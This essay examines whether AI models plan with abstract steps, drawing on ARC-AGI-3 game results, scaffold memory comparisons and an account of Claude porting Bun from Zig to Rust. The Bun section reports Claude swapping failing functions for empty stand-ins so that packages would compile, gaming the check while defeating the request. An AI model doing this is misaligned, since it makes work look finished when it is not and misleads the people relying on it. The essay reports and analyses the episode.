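On METR's timed tasks, someone else has already decided what counts as finished. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and goals can change as people work. METR's November update included work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models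 on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. These failures occur where the agent has to choose its own aims, but they need not be failures of planning, since the agent may also lack the knowledge or taste that the job requires.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026) tests this more directly with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no rules and no stated goal. It has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal, and apply what it learns to later, harder levels. The games do not rely on language or outside knowledge. People have solved all of them, though perhaps no single person could. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%.

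ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used 160 replays to study why the two models scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did but not use it as a step towards a goal. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned how to rotate a container by its fourth action and how to pour or dip paint by its sixth. It never combined these into a plan to turn the container and then dip it to reproduce the target picture.

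In other failures, the model did not revise its plan. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. GPT-5.5 had nearly the opposite problem. It often mentioned the right idea but went on considering others, such as Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi, without settling on a plan. The evidence on GPT-5.5's reasoning is less direct, because it comes from separate runs in which ARC Prize prompted the model to explain itself.

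Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of conditions as the earlier models and 99.9% when it could keep more of its earlier work, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. At maximum reasoning effort and with its earlier work available, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

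Scores from early and late 2026 may not be fully comparable. The original human baseline was the second-best player's result, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* found that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make that result impossible to match. A more lenient baseline would raise scores somewhat, but it could not turn the failures in those replays into successes.

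Finishing a game in few actions is better evidence of planning than finishing it at all. An agent that solved the games by trial and error would waste many actions. Astra used few, so it must have worked out much of what to do before acting. Its notes give some idea of how. In one game with mechanisms of adjustable length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists, in order, three changes to the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. Elsewhere it recorded the screen position of the control for each operation.

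"Extend mechanism 8 to length 3" looks like an abstract action because it names the result. The position of the control is stored separately, and the number of clicks presumably depends on the mechanism's current length. But it leaves fewer details open than "go to the airport", since there may be only one way to change a length. ARC Prize also did not test whether the notes guide the play. Researchers could easily test this by changing "to3" to "to2" and seeing whether Astra follows the altered plan, because in the standard set-up the notes are what the model carries forward from one request to the next.

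### Who divided up the Bun port

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, consisted largely of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig until 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, with up to 64 working at once, translated the Zig code into Rust between 3 and 14 May. The new version passed the whole test suite, which makes over a million checks, before Sumner merged it. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who created Bun and works at its owner, Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

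Sumner made the two largest decisions before Claude wrote any code. The first was to translate everything at once, because a gradual change would need temporary code to connect the old and new parts. Sumner based this decision on the experience of translating a similar program into Zig by hand. The second was to keep the old program's structure and leave improvements for later, so that Bun would keep its performance and features and the team could still maintain the code.

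The scaffold, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, handled the next level down. It ran about 50 workflows, most of them loops over a list of jobs. For each job, one copy of Claude did the work, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The jobs were first the 1,448 Zig files, then compiler errors, then commands that crashed, and then tests that failed.

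| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Translate everything at once and keep the old structure | Sumner |
| Order of the stages, from translation rules to passing tests | Sumner |
| Rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust | Sumner and Claude, in a three-hour conversation |
| Separate copies of Claude for writing and reviewing | Sumner, through the scaffold |
| Which file, error or test to work on next | Scaffold, from lists of files and reported failures |
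| How long the program should keep each piece of data | Claude, with other copies reviewing |
| Where to move code that stopped the program being split up | Claude |
| The new code and the corrections | Claude |

Claude had more influence than the table shows, because it also wrote or edited workflows at Sumner's request. Turning "fix every compiler error" into a loop with jobs, reviewers and corrections breaks a large task into smaller ones. But Sumner had already described the pattern, and he monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed them when something went wrong.

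Much of the plan also came from the old code. Programmers had divided it into files years earlier, so "translate this file" was already an abstract step. Under METR's rule, much of the port counts as many shorter tasks, because many workers could translate files in parallel. It was harder to divide the work of splitting the new program into about 100 packages, which Sumner wanted so that it would compile faster. Some parts of the code depended on each other in circles, so Claude had to consider the whole program when deciding where each part should go. Even here, Sumner had one workflow write down the new arrangement and another carry it out.

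An agent can complete a step in a way that doesn't serve the larger goal. When Sumner asked for all the packages to compile, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. This let the packages compile but defeated the purpose of the request. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

The other mistake got through. Claude temporarily set the size of certain storage blocks to 64, down from the original 2,048, and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value. The temporary value stayed, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached. Planning with abstract steps involves leaving details open, but the planner has to come back to them. This was one of 19 known errors that the port introduced, all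 since fixed. Most of the others were unrelated to planning and came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

### What the scaffold contributes

Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that much of the recent growth in time horizons probably comes from scaffolds and tools such as code interpreters, rather than from larger models. If so, a long horizon may describe the model and its tools together, with some of the planning done outside the model.

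The cleanest test would remove the planning from the scaffold and change nothing else. For the Bun port, the same model would get the old code, the tests and a one-line request. Sumner mentions such a prompt, "Rewrite Bun in Rust. Don't make any mistakes.", as an example of how to do the job badly, but never ran the comparison. The experiment on household agents trained with explicit subgoals comes closer to this test, since the agents solved more tasks when a penalty discouraged them from replacing subgoals too early. But those models were very small, and a stronger one may need less help.

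ARC Prize tested the same model, Astra, in two scaffolds that differ in memory rather than in planning. In the standard scaffold, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The other scaffold preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so Astra can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
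| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort when its earlier work was preserved, but more than 30 points lower when it had only its notes, even at maximum effort. An agent that loses its plan between requests can look like one that never had a plan, so a low score on a long task may reflect the scaffold's memory as much as the model's ability to plan. Oddly, when Astra had only its notes, it did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its working into the notes.

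Memory does not explain the whole improvement since the spring. With the same standard scaffold, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored under 1% and Astra scored 62.7%, so that difference comes from the model.

In a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened in the game. A search program did some of the looking ahead, as in AlphaZero. But AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules and the list of legal moves, whereas Astra had to discover the rules and decide what its programs should search over. This supports part of Marcus's argument, because the programs did some of the planning, but it also shows that a model can build the planning part of its own scaffold.

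### Borrowed steps or new ones

On one reading, models have borrowed the abstractions that people put into language and apply them well. The Bun port fits this reading, because translating file by file, getting the program to compile and then working through failing tests are all standard practice, and Sumner chose their order. In the early results on ARC-AGI-3, models applied borrowed abstractions where they didn't fit. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, and the models wasted actions testing rules from games they knew. The same reading can also explain why models do well in programming, where people have written down many useful steps, and worse in jobs where much of the skill is never written down.

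The other reading is that models form new abstractions when they need them, and Astra's play is the best evidence for it here. The games were designed to be unfamiliar, and the models of early 2026 failed at them despite having access to much the same human writing. Astra's steps referred to mechanisms it had just discovered, and it used those mechanisms efficiently enough to beat the typical human player.

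Astra borrowed the form of its steps, since "extend" and "retract" are ordinary English words and its shorthand looks like computer code. But it had to find for itself which changes in this game were worth treating as steps, much as people do when they learn a new machine. The two readings therefore overlap, and the disagreement is mostly about how closely a new step may resemble old ones and still count as new. On the stricter view, a system would have to invent a kind of step that its training data does not contain, and Astra's notes do not show that. Sumner's account can't settle the matter either, because people had supplied good steps from the start and Claude had little reason to look for others.

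LeCun's objection would hold on either reading. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he pointed out that language models could pass the bar exam, yet no machine could learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, as a teenager can, or learn to clear a dinner table as quickly as a ten-year-old. The same objection applies to success in code and mathematics, because a program's commands and a proof's symbols are already separate units with exact rules, and a computer can check the result. A robot has to find the units in a stream of images, and its predictions are never exact.

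Results from robotics mostly support him. In April 2026, a robot arm controlled by the hierarchical planner HWM still failed to move a box in four out of ten attempts. The next month, Claude translated half a million lines of code. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, and Newsroom America credits this for the rapid gains in coding and mathematics.

On the other side, METR found that time horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, although their lengths differed widely. Astra also worked out the rules of new games by acting in them and then planned with those rules, which counts against LeCun's claim that language models can give a plan only if they have trained on similar plans. But the games always respond to an action in the same way and have a fixed goal. Neither is true of a dinner table, so Astra's success doesn't test LeCun's claim about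 the physical world.
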